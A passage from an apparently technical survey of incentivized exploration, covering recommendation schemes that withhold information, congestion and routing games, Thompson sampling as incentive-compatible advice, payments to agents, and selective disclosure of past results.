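α = (1 − c)(p_0 − p) / [(1 − p_0)(c − p)].

At the moment of release, p equals p_0 and this share is zero. Users know the platform cannot have learned anything yet, so they would ignore a recommendation. As time passes, a breakthrough is more likely to have occurred, so the platform can over-recommend more. If the platform did no research of its own (ρ = 0), this process would never start.

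Che and Hörner illustrate this with c = 2/3, p_0 = 1/2, λ = 0.8, ρ = 0.25 and a discount rate of 0.1. The share of users who receive unwarranted recommendations rises from zero to 31% over the first 1.8 units of time. By then p has fallen to 0.35, and the platform stops recommending the film. A planner who could command users would have all of them watch until p reached the same level, which would take only 0.6 units of time. The stopping belief is the same because the net benefit of one more viewer does not depend on how the platform gets people to watch. With either policy, a good film has a 45% chance of being discovered before exploration ends.

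The platform does better if p_0 is at least c. It can then recommend the film to everyone until p reaches the planner's stopping belief. Users learn nothing from these recommendations, so their belief stays at p_0 and they keep watching. Under full transparency, they would stop as soon as p fell below c.

These results assume private recommendations. If everyone could see who received one, a recommendation to only some users would reveal that no breakthrough had occurred. A platform with public ratings must instead start recommending the film to everyone at a random moment, which makes learning slower on average.

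In an earlier version, *Optimal Design for Social Learning* (2015), Che and Hörner also let users choose when to ask for a recommendation, which gives them a reason to wait for others to explore. In that case, the best policy is for the platform to give no information at first, then issue a burst of unwarranted recommendations and gradually reduce their number. Che and Hörner also found that full transparency may be best if users' costs differ and the platform cannot observe them.

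### What agents know and what they gain

In all of these schemes, the principal sometimes recommends an option that it believes to be worse and does not tell the agent. Agents would want to know this, but the principal does not give them false beliefs, because in the models they know how it makes its recommendations and take this into account. In the running example, agent 3 knows that advice to take arm 2 has a 38% chance of being a test. It expects 0.77 from following the advice and 0.59 from arm 1, and both expectations are correct on average.

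Mansour and colleagues describe incentive-compatible exploration as fair because it lowers nobody's expected reward below what that agent would get by acting on the prior. This guarantee holds because an agent can always ignore the advice. The BIC condition is stronger, because it also rules out cases in which an agent could do better by using the advice as a clue and choosing a different arm.

Schemes of this kind can leave early agents worse off than full disclosure would. In the running example, agent 2 expects 0.08 less than it would if it saw the record, and agent 3 expects 0.036 less. Every later agent expects 0.072 more, so the total gain exceeds the total loss once there are five agents. Agent 2 gets no benefit from what the principal knows, because the principal uses the whole value of that information to induce exploration. The same is true of early users in Che and Hörner's main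 case, who expect only to break even when they follow a recommendation. The Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), describes such systems as better collectively, though they put more strain on some individuals.

Averages also don't show what happens to the agents who explore. If arm 1 gave a reward of 0.9, the principal sends agent 3 to an arm with an expected reward of 0.4, knowing that the agent would refuse if it had the same information. This may be acceptable when recommending a film or a route, but it is harder to defend for a medical treatment, because a good average doesn't help a patient who does badly.

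The defence also depends on agents knowing the rule and trusting the principal to follow it. A principal who wants faster learning has a reason to break it. In the running example, when arm 1 gives a reward of 0.9, the principal would rather test arm 2 on agent 2 than wait for agent 3. If agent 2 suspected that the principal always recommended arm 2, it would learn nothing from the advice and would choose arm 1.

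Che and Hörner suggest that a platform can make its promise credible through its reputation, because users can punish excessive recommendations by ignoring later ones. It can also limit how many recommendations it can make. For example, the music service Pandora employed musicologists who took about 20 minutes to classify a typical song, which limited how many songs it could recommend. But most users of a real platform have never seen its rule and cannot check how often it explores. If they believe that every recommendation is the platform's best guess, they are being misled, even if the rule would satisfy the BIC condition for people who understood it.

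## Exploration when agents' choices affect one another

A navigation app can measure how long an untested road takes by sending one driver down it, with little effect on other drivers' journeys. If the app advises most drivers in a city, each driver's journey also depends on the routes it recommends to the others. The recommendation schemes described so far do not cover this case, because they assume that each agent's reward depends only on its own choice.

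In *Bayesian Exploration*, Mansour and colleagues extend the model to agents whose choices affect one another. In each of T rounds, n new agents arrive, play a game once and leave. Their payoffs depend on the joint action (the list of all n agents' actions) and on an unknown state θ that never changes. The principal privately recommends an action to each agent and then sees all the choices and payoffs. As before, agents do not see earlier results. They also do not see what the principal tells the others.

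The BIC condition now has to hold for each agent on the assumption that the others comply. If u_i is agent i's payoff and a_−i stands for the actions recommended to the other agents, then

E[u_i(a_i, a_−i; θ) − u_i(a′, a_−i; θ) | agent i is told a_i, and earlier agents followed their advice] ≥ 0

for every alternative action a′. Advice with this property is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because no agent gains by disobeying alone, and it is correlated because the principal can coordinate what it tells different agents.

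### Two drivers and two roads

Suppose two new drivers arrive each day. The old road takes 30 minutes however many drivers use it. The new road is good with probability 2/3, in which case it takes 12 minutes if one driver uses it and 24 if both do. If it is bad, those times are 40 and 80 minutes.

On the first day nobody knows whether the new road is good. A driver alone on it expects a journey of 21.3 minutes, and two drivers would expect 42.7 minutes each. The principal can therefore send one driver to each road, and both will comply, revealing whether the new road is good.

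From the second day, a planner would send one driver to the new road if it is good and neither if it is bad. Announcing whether the road is good would not achieve this, because both drivers take the new road when they know it is good. Always choosing the same driver for the new road fails too, because the other driver would always be told to take the old road and so would learn nothing from the advice. That driver would expect the new road to take 29.3 minutes (24 if it is good, 40 if it is bad) and would disobey.

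The principal can solve the problem by choosing at random which driver to send to the new road when it is good. Advice to take the old road then lowers a driver's estimate of the probability that the new road is good from 2/3 to 1/2. A driver who disobeyed would expect a 32-minute trip, so both drivers comply. The principal has to make a single draw for the pair, because separate coin tosses would sometimes send both drivers to the same road.

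| Advice from the second day | Total minutes if new road is good | Total minutes if new road is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver to each road, whatever the state | 42 | 70 | 51.3 |
| Announce the state | 48 | 60 | 52.0 |
| Private random advice | 42 | 60 | 48.0 |

Announcing the state is slightly worse here than ignoring it. Drivers can also lose from learning of additional routes, as Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Informational Braess' Paradox*. They identified a class of simple road networks in which the drivers who receive this information never end up worse off, and proved that in every other network these drivers can end up worse off for some travel times.

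Congestion also makes long-lived drivers less willing to explore if others will hear the result. Meigs, Parise and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing*, give an example with 40 drivers who each travel twice. If one driver tests a risky road and finds it good, that driver can use it alone on the second trip, which then takes 0.9 minutes. If everyone hears the news, 26 drivers take the road and the trip takes about 23 minutes. A driver is therefore willing to test the road if the probability that it is good is above 0.50 when the result stays private, but only above 0.57 when it becomes public. A planner would want the road tested if that probability is above 0.05. The best scheme is to tell some of the other drivers the result, but few enough that testing the road is still worthwhile.

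In *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games*, Li and Duan (2024) combine two methods that each fail alone in their model. They hide all information from one group of drivers and give the other group random recommendations, with probabilities that depend on road conditions.

### Finding every joint action that advice can bring about

Mansour and colleagues call a joint action explorable in a given state if some BIC rule recommends it with positive probability in some round when that state is true. In the example, all four joint actions are explorable on the first day. A driver sent to the new road gains 8.7 minutes on average if alone there and loses 12.7 if the other driver is there too, so the principal can occasionally send both and each will still be willing to comply. It can also occasionally send neither.

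Now suppose a bad new road takes 90 minutes per driver instead of 40. A driver alone on it would expect a 38-minute trip, so no advice can get anyone to leave the old road, which is known to take 30. The only explorable joint action is for both drivers to take the old road.

Exploration becomes possible again if the old road's time is also unknown and equally likely to be 20 or 40 minutes. Both drivers take the old road on the first day, because they expect it to take 30 minutes, and the principal learns its true time. If it takes 40 minutes, a driver sent alone to the new road saves 2 minutes on average. If it takes 20, the driver loses 18. The principal can therefore send one driver to the new road every time the old road is slow, and with probability up to 1/9 when it is fast. A little of the 2-minute gain can also offset the loss from occasionally sending both drivers to the new road.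 The principal can now explore all four joint actions, though it could explore only one at first.

The set of explorable joint actions can also depend on the state. Suppose the old road again takes 20 or 40 minutes, but everyone knows that the new road takes exactly 40 minutes for one driver and 80 each for two. When the old road is slow, the principal can send one driver to the new road, because that driver loses nothing. But no driver ever gains by taking the new road, so a driver who saw any chance that the old road is fast would refuse. The new road is therefore explorable only when the old road is slow, and the principal does not know in advance whether it is.

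The algorithm in *Bayesian Exploration* finds this set in phases:

1. Given what the principal knows, it computes a BIC rule that gives every currently explorable joint action a positive probability. Such a rule exists because a random mixture of BIC rules is also BIC.
2. It follows this rule for enough rounds to try each of these joint actions at least once.
3. It adds the results to what the principal knows and starts the next phase.

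Independent draws in step 2 could miss a joint action by chance. The algorithm therefore secretly reserves one randomly chosen round for each joint action and adjusts the probabilities in the other rounds to compensate. From an agent's point of view, every round still follows the rule from step 1, so the incentives are unchanged. If the least likely joint action has a probability of 1%, a phase of 100 rounds is long enough to try every joint action, provided there are fewer than 100 of them.

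Once a phase adds nothing new, later phases cannot add anything either, because they would start from the same information. The algorithm therefore never needs more phases than there are joint actions. It always runs that many, even if some turn out to be unnecessary, because agents know which round they are in and a schedule that varied with the results would give them information.

### Why more information cannot hurt the principal

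The algorithm would not be reliable if learning something could make a joint action unexplorable. In game theory, claims that a player cannot lose by knowing more are sometimes false. Here, agents know that the principal has learned more and may interpret the same advice differently.

Mansour and colleagues prove the claim by having the better-informed principal imitate the less informed one. Suppose signal S is at least as informative as signal S′, meaning that someone who knows S would learn nothing more about the state from S′. A principal who sees S can draw an artificial S′ at random, with the probabilities that S implies, and give the advice that a principal who saw S′ would give. Each combination of advice and state is then as likely as it would be under S′, so agents have the same reasons to comply and the principal gets the same expected reward. Any joint action that is explorable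 under S′ is therefore explorable under S, and the principal may do better by using S directly. The proof works only if the principal can commit to a rule, since agents must believe that it will not use its extra information in some other way.

Therefore, no BIC rule can explore more than the algorithm does. Whatever another rule recommends in its first round must be explorable with no information, so the algorithm tries it in its first phase. If the algorithm has tried everything the other rule tried before round t, it has at least as much information as that rule had, and can explore whatever that rule recommends in round t.

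### Regret against the best compatible rule

A standard bandit algorithm is judged against the best action, but no BIC rule can meet that standard here. If the old road takes 30 minutes and the new road takes 90 when it is bad, a planner who knew the state would average 48 minutes a day for the two drivers. Every BIC rule averages at least 60, so its regret against the planner would grow by at least 12 minutes a day.

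Even after the principal has explored everything, agents may refuse the best joint action. In the example where a bad new road takes 40 minutes, suppose the road is good with probability 0.8 instead of 2/3. A driver told to take the old road now thinks the new one is probably good and expects it to take 29.3 minutes, so the driver would take it instead and the planner's policy fails. The best BIC rule sends one driver to the new road about 13% of the time even when the principal knows the road is bad. A driver who disobeys then risks meeting the other driver there and taking 80 minutes. The daily average is 45.9 minutes under this rule, compared with 45.6 under the planner's policy.

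*On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for private advice to drivers to achieve the outcome a planner would choose. The conditions apply to certain networks in which travel times rise linearly with traffic. The planner already knows the state and advises a very large number of drivers.

Mansour and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with the highest expected reward that any BIC rule achieves in any single round. If payoffs are fixed given the state, regret against this benchmark stays below a constant regardless of the number of rounds. The algorithm explores for a limited time and then uses the best BIC rule given what it has learned. In the original example, total regret is 3.3 minutes, all of it on the first day.

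With noisy payoffs, regret is of order log T because the principal must repeat each phase until it can identify the state from average payoffs. Suppose two drivers have four joint actions, which gives eight averages to estimate, and any two states differ by at least ζ in some payoff. With d results for each joint action, the chance that any average is wrong by ζ/2 or more is at most 16e^(−dζ²/2). For mistakes to add only a constant to total regret, this chance must be about 1/T, so d must grow like log T. For ζ = 0.1 and a million rounds, d is about 3,300. Mansour and colleagues use Lai and Robbins's lower bound to show that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable even with one agent per round and two arms.

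Noise also makes the benchmark slightly weaker. A small chance that the principal has misread the data could lead an indifferent agent to disobey. The benchmark is therefore limited to rules under which every agent expects to lose at least some fixed amount δ by disobeying.

The constants in both results depend on the prior and can be very large. The algorithm also learns about each joint action separately, and 20 drivers choosing between two roads have more than a million joint actions. On real roads, knowing how many drivers take each route may be enough, which leaves only 21 cases, but the general algorithm does not use such structure. Its guarantees assume that every agent complies.

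### A principal with other aims

None of these results requires the principal to care about the agents' total payoff. It might instead want to maximise the payoff of the worst-off agent in each round, or to harm the agents. With one agent per round, the BIC condition protects agents from a principal who wants to harm them, because each can ignore the advice. When several agents interact, an agent who ignores the advice can still be harmed by others who follow theirs.

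Suppose two drivers share a main road that takes 30 minutes, and a shortcut is equally likely to be open or flooded. If it is open, a driver who takes it saves 5 minutes but delays the other driver by 10 when rejoining the road. If it is flooded, a driver who takes it loses 20 minutes. Without advice, both drivers stay on the main road. If a principal knows that the shortcut is open and tells both drivers to take it, each complies, because doing so saves 5 minutes whatever the other driver does. Both journeys then take 35 minutes, compared with 30 when the shortcut is flooded and both drivers stay on the main road. The advice therefore raises each driver's average time from 30 minutes to 32.5.

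### Agents who pass through several states

In medical treatment, a patient's choice at one visit affects their condition at the next. Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning*, study incentives in problems of this kind. Each agent passes through H stages. At each stage, the agent is in some state, such as a patient's condition, and its action determines its reward and its next state. Before starting, the agent chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every state and stage. Each new agent faces the same problem from the beginning, and the principal wants agents to try every reachable combination of state, action and stage.

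Hidden exploration could require far too many agents if the principal treated each policy as an arm, because the number of agents needed can grow exponentially with the number of arms. With three states, two actions and three stages, there are only 18 combinations of state, action and stage to try, but there are 2⁹ = 512 policies, so the method could need roughly e⁵¹², or 10²²², agents. Most of this exploration would be wasted, because many policies pass through the same combinations. The principal also cannot just recommend a policy that reaches an untried combination, because it may not know which policies do.

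Simchowitz and Slivkins replace the direct recommendation with a method they call hidden hallucination. The principal shows each agent a record of some earlier agents' paths and rewards. The rewards are usually genuine, but for one randomly chosen agent in each phase, the principal replaces them with low invented rewards that make everything already tried look poor. This agent then chooses a policy that leads to something untried, so the principal does not have to work out which policy to recommend.

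The agent knows that the rewards may be invented, so the method works only if invention is rare enough. Let n be the number of agents in a phase, and q the probability that all the combinations tried so far really have such low rewards. An agent who sees a record with low rewards gives odds of (n − 1)q to 1 that it is genuine, so n must be much larger than 1/q. If the 18 combinations have independent rewards that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, q can be nearly as small as 1/2¹⁸. The theorem for problems without randomness then sets n at about 9.4 million, and the method needs at most 18 phases, or about 170 million agents. This is far below 10²²², but the number of agents needed still grows exponentially with the number of combinations.

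The record contains only the paths of earlier agents who saw invented rewards. Agents who saw genuine rewards chose their policies in response to them, so their paths could reveal the true rewards and expose the invented ones. By the revelation principle, the principal can recommend the policy that the agent would choose after seeing this false record, without showing it to anyone.

If agents exploit the data once exploration is complete, Bayesian regret over K agents is of order K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This bound requires a large enough K and a prior under which each combination is either never reachable or always reachable with at least some minimum probability. Algorithms that do not have to persuade agents achieve regret of order √K, and Simchowitz and Slivkins leave open whether a principal can match this. They also assume that agents commit to a whole policy at the start,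 so the proof does not cover a patient who can reconsider at every visit and would have more opportunities to abandon the advice.

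## The cost of inducing exploration

Hidden exploration runs a bandit algorithm in only a fraction ε of rounds, which multiplies worst-case regret by about 1/√ε. If ε is 1%, this regret is about ten times as high as it would be if agents obeyed, however long the process runs. In *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, Sellke and Slivkins (2020) found that, for independent arms, a principal can limit the loss to an initial period, though this period can be very long.

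### Thompson sampling as advice

Thompson sampling takes a random draw from the posterior and recommends the arm that is best in that draw, so it recommends each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. Sellke and Slivkins proved that if the arms are independent under the prior, these recommendations are Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) once the principal has enough results from every arm.

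Suppose, for example, that rewards are 0 or 1 and that agents think arm 1's average reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They started with the same belief about arm 2, but then heard of one failure, which lowered its expected average to 1/3. The principal has further results that agents cannot see.

| Further results from each arm | Expected advantage of arm 2 over arm 1 when recommended |
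|---|---|
| 0 | −0.167 |
| 1 | −0.042 |
| 2 | +0.025 |
| unlimited | +0.250 |

Without data, a recommendation is a random draw from the prior and gives the agent no information, so the agent prefers arm 1. Two results from each arm are enough to make the advice worth following.

For the general proof, let m_i be the principal's estimate of arm i's average, and let A* be the best arm. Given the data, Thompson sampling recommends arm i exactly as often as arm i is best. An agent told to take arm i therefore prefers it to arm j if

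E[(m_i − m_j) · 1{A* = i}] ≥ 0.

If the estimates were exact, this would hold with slack, because the left side would be at least ε_TS · P(A* = i), where ε_TS is the smallest value of E[max(μ_i − μ_j, 0)] over all pairs of arms. This bound uses independence, under which a high μ_i makes it more likely both that arm i is best and that it beats arm j by a wide margin.

With n results per arm, the estimates are wrong by about 1/√n. The resulting error in the left side is at most of order P(A* = i) · √(log(1/δ_TS)/n), where δ_TS is the probability that the least promising arm is best. The advice is therefore BIC if n is at least a constant times

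log(1/δ_TS) / ε_TS².

In the example, ε_TS is 1/12 and δ_TS is 1/3, so this expression is about 158, although two results were enough. The formula is more useful for showing how n grows with the number of arms, K. If the priors come from a fixed finite collection, n grows at most in proportion to K, provided that any arm in the collection could turn out worse than the expected value of any other. For Beta priors with bounded parameters, n grows only like log K.

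Once Thompson sampling's advice is Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC), it stays BIC as more data arrive. A success on arm i raises both the arm's estimated mean and its probability of being best, so on average each new result strengthens the case for following the advice. If all arms have the same prior mean, Thompson sampling is BIC from the first round.

The principal has to choose in advance the round in which it switches to Thompson sampling, so that agents can't infer anything about the results from the timing. Total Bayesian regret is then at most the length of the initial period plus a term of order √(KT). A rate of √(KT) is the best possible even for a planner who can dictate agents' choices.

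### Collecting the first results

Sellke and Slivkins also designed a BIC algorithm for the initial period. It works through the arms in order of prior mean, in phases of N agents. For each new arm, it starts from an unlikely event that makes the new arm look best, such as every early result from the previous arms being 0. This lets it explore the new arm with a tiny probability p.

The algorithm then increases this probability. Agents don't know whether the principal has explored the arm. If the principal has, it can recommend the arm when the results look good, which benefits agents by an average amount λ. This benefit offsets the loss from exploring the arm in a further λp of cases, so the probability that the principal has explored the arm rises from p to (1 + λ)p in each phase. If p starts at one in a million and λ is 0.05, the principal is certain to have explored the arm after about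 283 phases. If it instead explored with a constant probability of one in a million per phase, it would need about a million phases on average.

### When the initial period is very long

No BIC rule can avoid a long initial period for some priors. Suppose a rule guarantees that at least one of the first T agents tries arm 2, and let n be the number who do. Each of them must expect arm 2 to be at least as good as arm 1, so E[n(μ_2 − μ_1)] cannot be negative. The principal can do no better than n = T when arm 2 is better and n = 1 when it is worse. Therefore

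T ≥ E[max(μ_1 − μ_2, 0)] / E[max(μ_2 − μ_1, 0)].

Suppose agents expect averages of 0.6 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2, with independent Normal uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 0.07 for both arms, T must be at least about 250. If it is 0.035, equivalent to four times as much past evidence, T must be at least about 680,000. Sellke and Slivkins show that the time needed can grow exponentially with the amount of evidence behind the prior.

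Strong beliefs about a single arm, such as a familiar restaurant competing with a new one, are much less harmful. If only arm 1's standard deviation shrinks, even to zero, the bound in this example stays below 5,000. The exponential growth requires strong beliefs about at least two arms.

Having many arms can also make the period very long. Suppose 100 arms have averages spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and one additional arm averages either 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. An agent told to take the additional arm could instead pick one of the others at random, which is almost certain to be better on average. The same argument then gives a bound of about 200,000 agents, or more than 200 million with 200 other arms.

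Sellke and Slivkins found that if every arm has some chance of exceeding the highest prior mean, the time needed to try them all grows only polynomially with K, and an improved algorithm collects a fixed number of results per arm in time proportional to K. If some arm has no such chance, the time can grow exponentially. But the further arm in the example is best only if all 100 others average below 0.4, so a principal who cares about rewards would lose almost nothing by never trying it. The bounds measure how long it takes to try every arm, and Sellke and Slivkins leave open whether a principal could achieve much lower regret during the initial period.

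### Choices with many parts

Many recommendations combine several items, such as the road sections on a route or the clothes in an outfit. *Incentivizing Combinatorial Bandit Exploration* (Hu, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) calls these items atoms and assumes that their rewards are independent and that the principal sees each reward. The number of combinations may be exponential in the number of atoms, d. Under mild conditions on the priors, Thompson sampling still becomes BIC once the principal has enough results for each atom, and the number needed grows only polynomially with d.

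Collecting the initial samples is harder. Hu and colleagues' methods need a number of rounds exponential in d, the number of atoms, in a standard special case, and exponential in d³ more generally. Sellke (2023), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, reduced this to a polynomial in d divided by a measure of how easily the principal can persuade agents to try each atom. This measure can be very small, in which case the number of rounds needed may still be large.

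Sellke also studied problems in which rewards depend linearly on d features, so that the options are correlated. A polynomial number of well-spread results is again enough for Thompson sampling to be BIC, under conditions on the prior and the options. But Thompson sampling is no longer guaranteed to stay BIC. In one example with two features and three options, it is BIC in the first round but not in the second.

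The length of the initial period can also be exponential in d here. In Sellke's example, the options form a shape with corners, and the option that looks best under the prior is at a corner. A small amount of new information doesn't change which option looks best, so agents don't try anything new.

*Geometry Meets Incentives* shows that this obstacle disappears if the options form a ball, so that agents can choose any direction in the space of features. Any new information then tilts the best-looking direction slightly. The principal can point the tilt towards a feature it knows little about, and use the results to at least double the next tilt. Even if the first tilt is exponentially small in d, the number of doublings needed grows only in proportion to d, and the length of the whole initial period is polynomial.

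*Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024) extended the approach to users whose tastes the principal cannot see and to messages that include supporting information. Its guarantee depends only on the initial data, so it still holds if some agents later ignore the advice. The paper also proved that UCB and some greedy algorithms are BIC with enough initial data, though its analysis favours Thompson sampling.

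### Paying agents who see everything

A principal who can pay agents can induce exploration without hiding information from them. In *Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014), agents are myopic and see the full history. To get an agent to take an arm other than the one that looks best, the principal pays the difference between the two arms' expected rewards.

Rewards and payments one round later count γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. Let OPT be the total discounted reward that a planner who could command would expect. Frazier and colleagues asked which combinations of lost reward and payment a principal can guarantee on every problem with independent arms. If a is the share of OPT lost and b is the total payment as a share of OPT, the principal can guarantee the pair when

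√a + √b > √γ,

and cannot when the left side is smaller. For γ = 0.9, the boundary includes these points:

| Reward lost, share of OPT | Payment, share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 0% |

One type of problem, known as "diamonds in the rough", produces every point on the curve. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a familiar arm always pays 5.5. There are also countless untested arms, each with a one-in-a-million chance of paying a million in every round and otherwise paying nothing. Testing one yields an average of 1 immediately, plus 9 in discounted future payoffs from the chance to keep using a good arm. A planner who kept testing until one paid would expect a discounted total of 100, while agents who always took the familiar arm would get 55.

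Each test costs the principal 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. If the principal pays half of the agents to test, the expected total reward is 77.5 and the expected total payment is 22.5, as shown in the middle row of the table.

Other values of the familiar arm give the rest of the curve. Let the familiar arm's total be a share 1 − γu of OPT, where u is between 0 and 1. If the principal pays a share q of agents to test, it loses a = (1 − q)γu and pays b = qγ(1 − u), so a/u + b/(1 − u) = γ. To guarantee a pair (a, b) on every problem, the principal therefore needs a/u + b/(1 − u) to be at least γ for every u. The minimum over u is (√a + √b)², so the condition is (√a + √b)² ≥ γ.

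Frazier and colleagues use policies they call time-expanded to show that the principal can reach the curve on all other problems. With some probability, the principal lets the agent choose freely in a given round, and otherwise pays the agent to choose the arm that an optimal policy would pick. Because the paid rounds are spread out, that optimal policy must be the one for a less patient planner.

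These are worst cases, and the cost can be far lower. In the running example, where arm 1's reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4, the principal only has to pay the first agent 0.10 to take arm 2. Every later agent can see from the result which arm to choose, so no further payment is needed.

### Users who differ

A professional photographer may refuse a discount that would persuade an amateur to try an unknown camera. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) models users who value money at different rates. The principal has only a signal of each user's rate, such as past purchases. In the diamonds example, a user who values money at half the usual rate needs a payment of 9 instead of 4.5. If the principal can't tell users apart, it must either overpay some or fail to persuade others.

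Han and colleagues measure success by total reward minus λ times total payment, where λ is between 0 and 1. The best share of OPT that a principal can guarantee is 1 − p*γ, where p* depends on how users value money and how much the signal reveals about them. A more informative signal never lowers this guarantee. If everyone values money at the usual rate, the earlier curve implies p* = λ/(1 + λ). With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the guarantee is 70%, which the principal achieves by losing 10% of OPT in reward and paying users 40% of OPT.

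The principal also has to see which arm each agent chose. A funding agency that sees only a scientist's results may not know whether they came from an ambitious project or a lucky accident. Han and colleagues show that payments based only on rewards cannot get agents to choose the optimal arms.

Diverse tastes can partly replace deliberate exploration, so they can also reduce the need for payment. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) describes a model by Chen, Frazier and Kempe in which every arm is the favourite of some users. The principal knows how common each taste is, and Chen and colleagues bound both the regret and the payments. Payments matter mainly when poor early results have driven away even the users who would like an arm. The 2020 paper drops the assumption about tastes, and its payment scheme does not require the principal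 to know the current user's circumstances.

### Hidden information or money

The two tools put the cost of exploration on different people. The table compares expected rewards in the running example, including any payment.

| | Full disclosure | Recommendations | Full disclosure with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Agent 3 | 0.628 | 0.592 | 0.70 |
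| Each later agent | 0.628 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Principal's total payment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Recommendations leave agents 2 and 3 worse off than full disclosure would. With payment, no agent is worse off, and the principal bears the cost. An online shop could easily recover such a small sum, but ethical concerns might prevent a public health agency from paying patients.

Information can induce exploration only if agents cannot see earlier outcomes for themselves, and even a small leak can cause problems. Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2018), in *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users*, describe an innkeeper who wants guests to test a new restaurant. Each guest meets the previous one and learns where they ate and whether they enjoyed it. Guests initially favour the new restaurant, but a guest whose predecessor went to the familiar one infers that somebody had a bad meal, and eats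 there too.

Bahar and colleagues show that the innkeeper can solve this problem with an arbitrarily small total budget. The innkeeper gives no advice to the first K guests. If they all try the new restaurant and most like it, the innkeeper usually knows it is good, but sometimes hides this by announcing a testing phase. In all other cases, the innkeeper announces a testing phase. Guests who hear the announcement therefore still think the new restaurant may be good, and the innkeeper chooses how often to hide good news so that they are willing to switch when told to.

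During the testing phase, the innkeeper sends a guest to the new restaurant if the previous guest chose the familiar one, and to the familiar restaurant if the previous guest had a bad meal at the new one. The phase ends when there are enough results or when it reaches a time limit. The time limit slightly changes what guests infer from the advice, so the innkeeper makes small payments to compensate. A longer phase requires less money, so with enough guests the innkeeper can make the budget as small as desired.

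A principal can also buy the initial results and then rely on hidden information. Sellke points out that the total payment then doesn't grow with the number of agents, because Thompson sampling needs no further payments. Earlier schemes for linear problems, including the 2020 one, have payment bounds of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the comparison is imperfect because they assume that agents rely on observed averages instead of a shared prior. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that each restaurant on a platform could pay an entry fee to cover its own initial results. For Beta priors with bounded parameters, the fee would need to grow only like log K.

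Paying users to explore may make their reports less reliable, however. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) assumes that a payment can shift the reward a user reports, that larger payments can shift it further, and that the principal cannot separate this shift from the true reward. If a discount makes diners rate a restaurant more generously, a principal that pays for the initial ratings would base its later advice on inflated estimates of the restaurants it knows least about.

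## Agents with their own beliefs and sources of information

The recommendation schemes work only if the principal can predict how agents will respond to its advice. In the running example, the principal recommends arm 2 to the second agent whenever arm 1's reward r is at most 0.8. The agent complies because, after receiving this recommendation, it expects a reward of 0.4 from either arm.

An agent would refuse a recommendation of arm 2 if they expected only 0.35 from it, or if a friend had told them that arm 1 paid 0.7. They would also refuse if they suspected the principal of recommending arm 2 whenever r was below 0.9, because arm 1 would then be worth 0.45 on average. An agent who could not do the calculation might follow the recommendation or refuse it.

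The schemes therefore depend on four assumptions: everyone has the same prior and the principal knows it, the principal follows its announced rule, agents reason by Bayes' rule, and agents learn nothing from anyone else. Several later models relax some of these assumptions, but none drops all four.

### Showing agents past results instead of advice

In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the principal can send agents only genuine past results. The principal decides whose results each agent will see before the first agent arrives, so it can't select results that make a particular arm look good. An agent who sees someone's result also sees everything that person saw, and so doesn't have to guess what hidden evidence led to that person's choice.

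This makes a simple model of behaviour plausible. Each agent estimates the average reward of every arm and takes the arm with the highest estimate. If an agent has seen n results from an arm, and n is at least a fixed number m, its estimate must lie within 1/(16√n) of the observed average. If n is less than m, the estimate can be anything, except that it must be at least 1/3 when n is zero. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the true averages lie between 1/3 and 2/3.

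Agents may be slightly optimistic or pessimistic, and the principal doesn't need to know their priors. Bayesian agents with Beta priors also fit the model if m is large enough. But agents in this model can vary much less than the η-confident agents described earlier. After 100 results, an estimate can differ from the observed average by at most 0.006, whereas an ordinary 95% range extends about 0.1 either way.

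Exploration comes from focus groups, which are short lines of agents who see only the results of those before them in the group. Suppose there are two arms and m is 2. With probability at least 1/9, the first two rewards in a group are both 0. If both came from arm 1, the third agent's estimate is below 0.05 for arm 1 and at least 1/3 for arm 2, so it tries arm 2. If the second agent switched arms, the group has already tried both. Although an unlucky start can turn everybody away from a good arm forever when all agents see every result, the same kind of bad luck across many separate groups ensures that some of them try each arm.

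In the simplest policy, G focus groups come first and every later agent sees all results. Each arm then gets a number of results proportional to G, so later agents' estimates are wrong by about √(log T / G). Total regret is at most of order

G + T · √(log T / G),

which is smallest when G is about T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Regret is then also of order T^(2/3), the rate of a lone learner who explores on a fixed schedule.

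This takes many more groups when agents hold stubborn initial opinions. If m were 10 instead of 2, the same argument would guarantee only that one group in 59,049 tries both arms. The constant in the regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of arms.

The groups must be separate. If everyone can read the reviews of the same few early customers, such as celebrities, and those customers settle on the worse arm after an unlucky start, everyone else may follow them. Immorlica and colleagues show that with on the order of √(log T) such customers, this happens with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

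Delays within a group can also prevent exploration. If a group's first members cannot see one another's reviews, they may all take the same arm. Later members then have such an accurate estimate of that arm that they are very unlikely to see results poor enough to make them try the other.

### Making exploration depend on the results

The two-level policy uses the same number of focus groups whether one arm is far better or the two are nearly equal. An efficient learner would explore less when one arm is far better, but the principal fixes in advance who sees what and cannot add groups in response to results.

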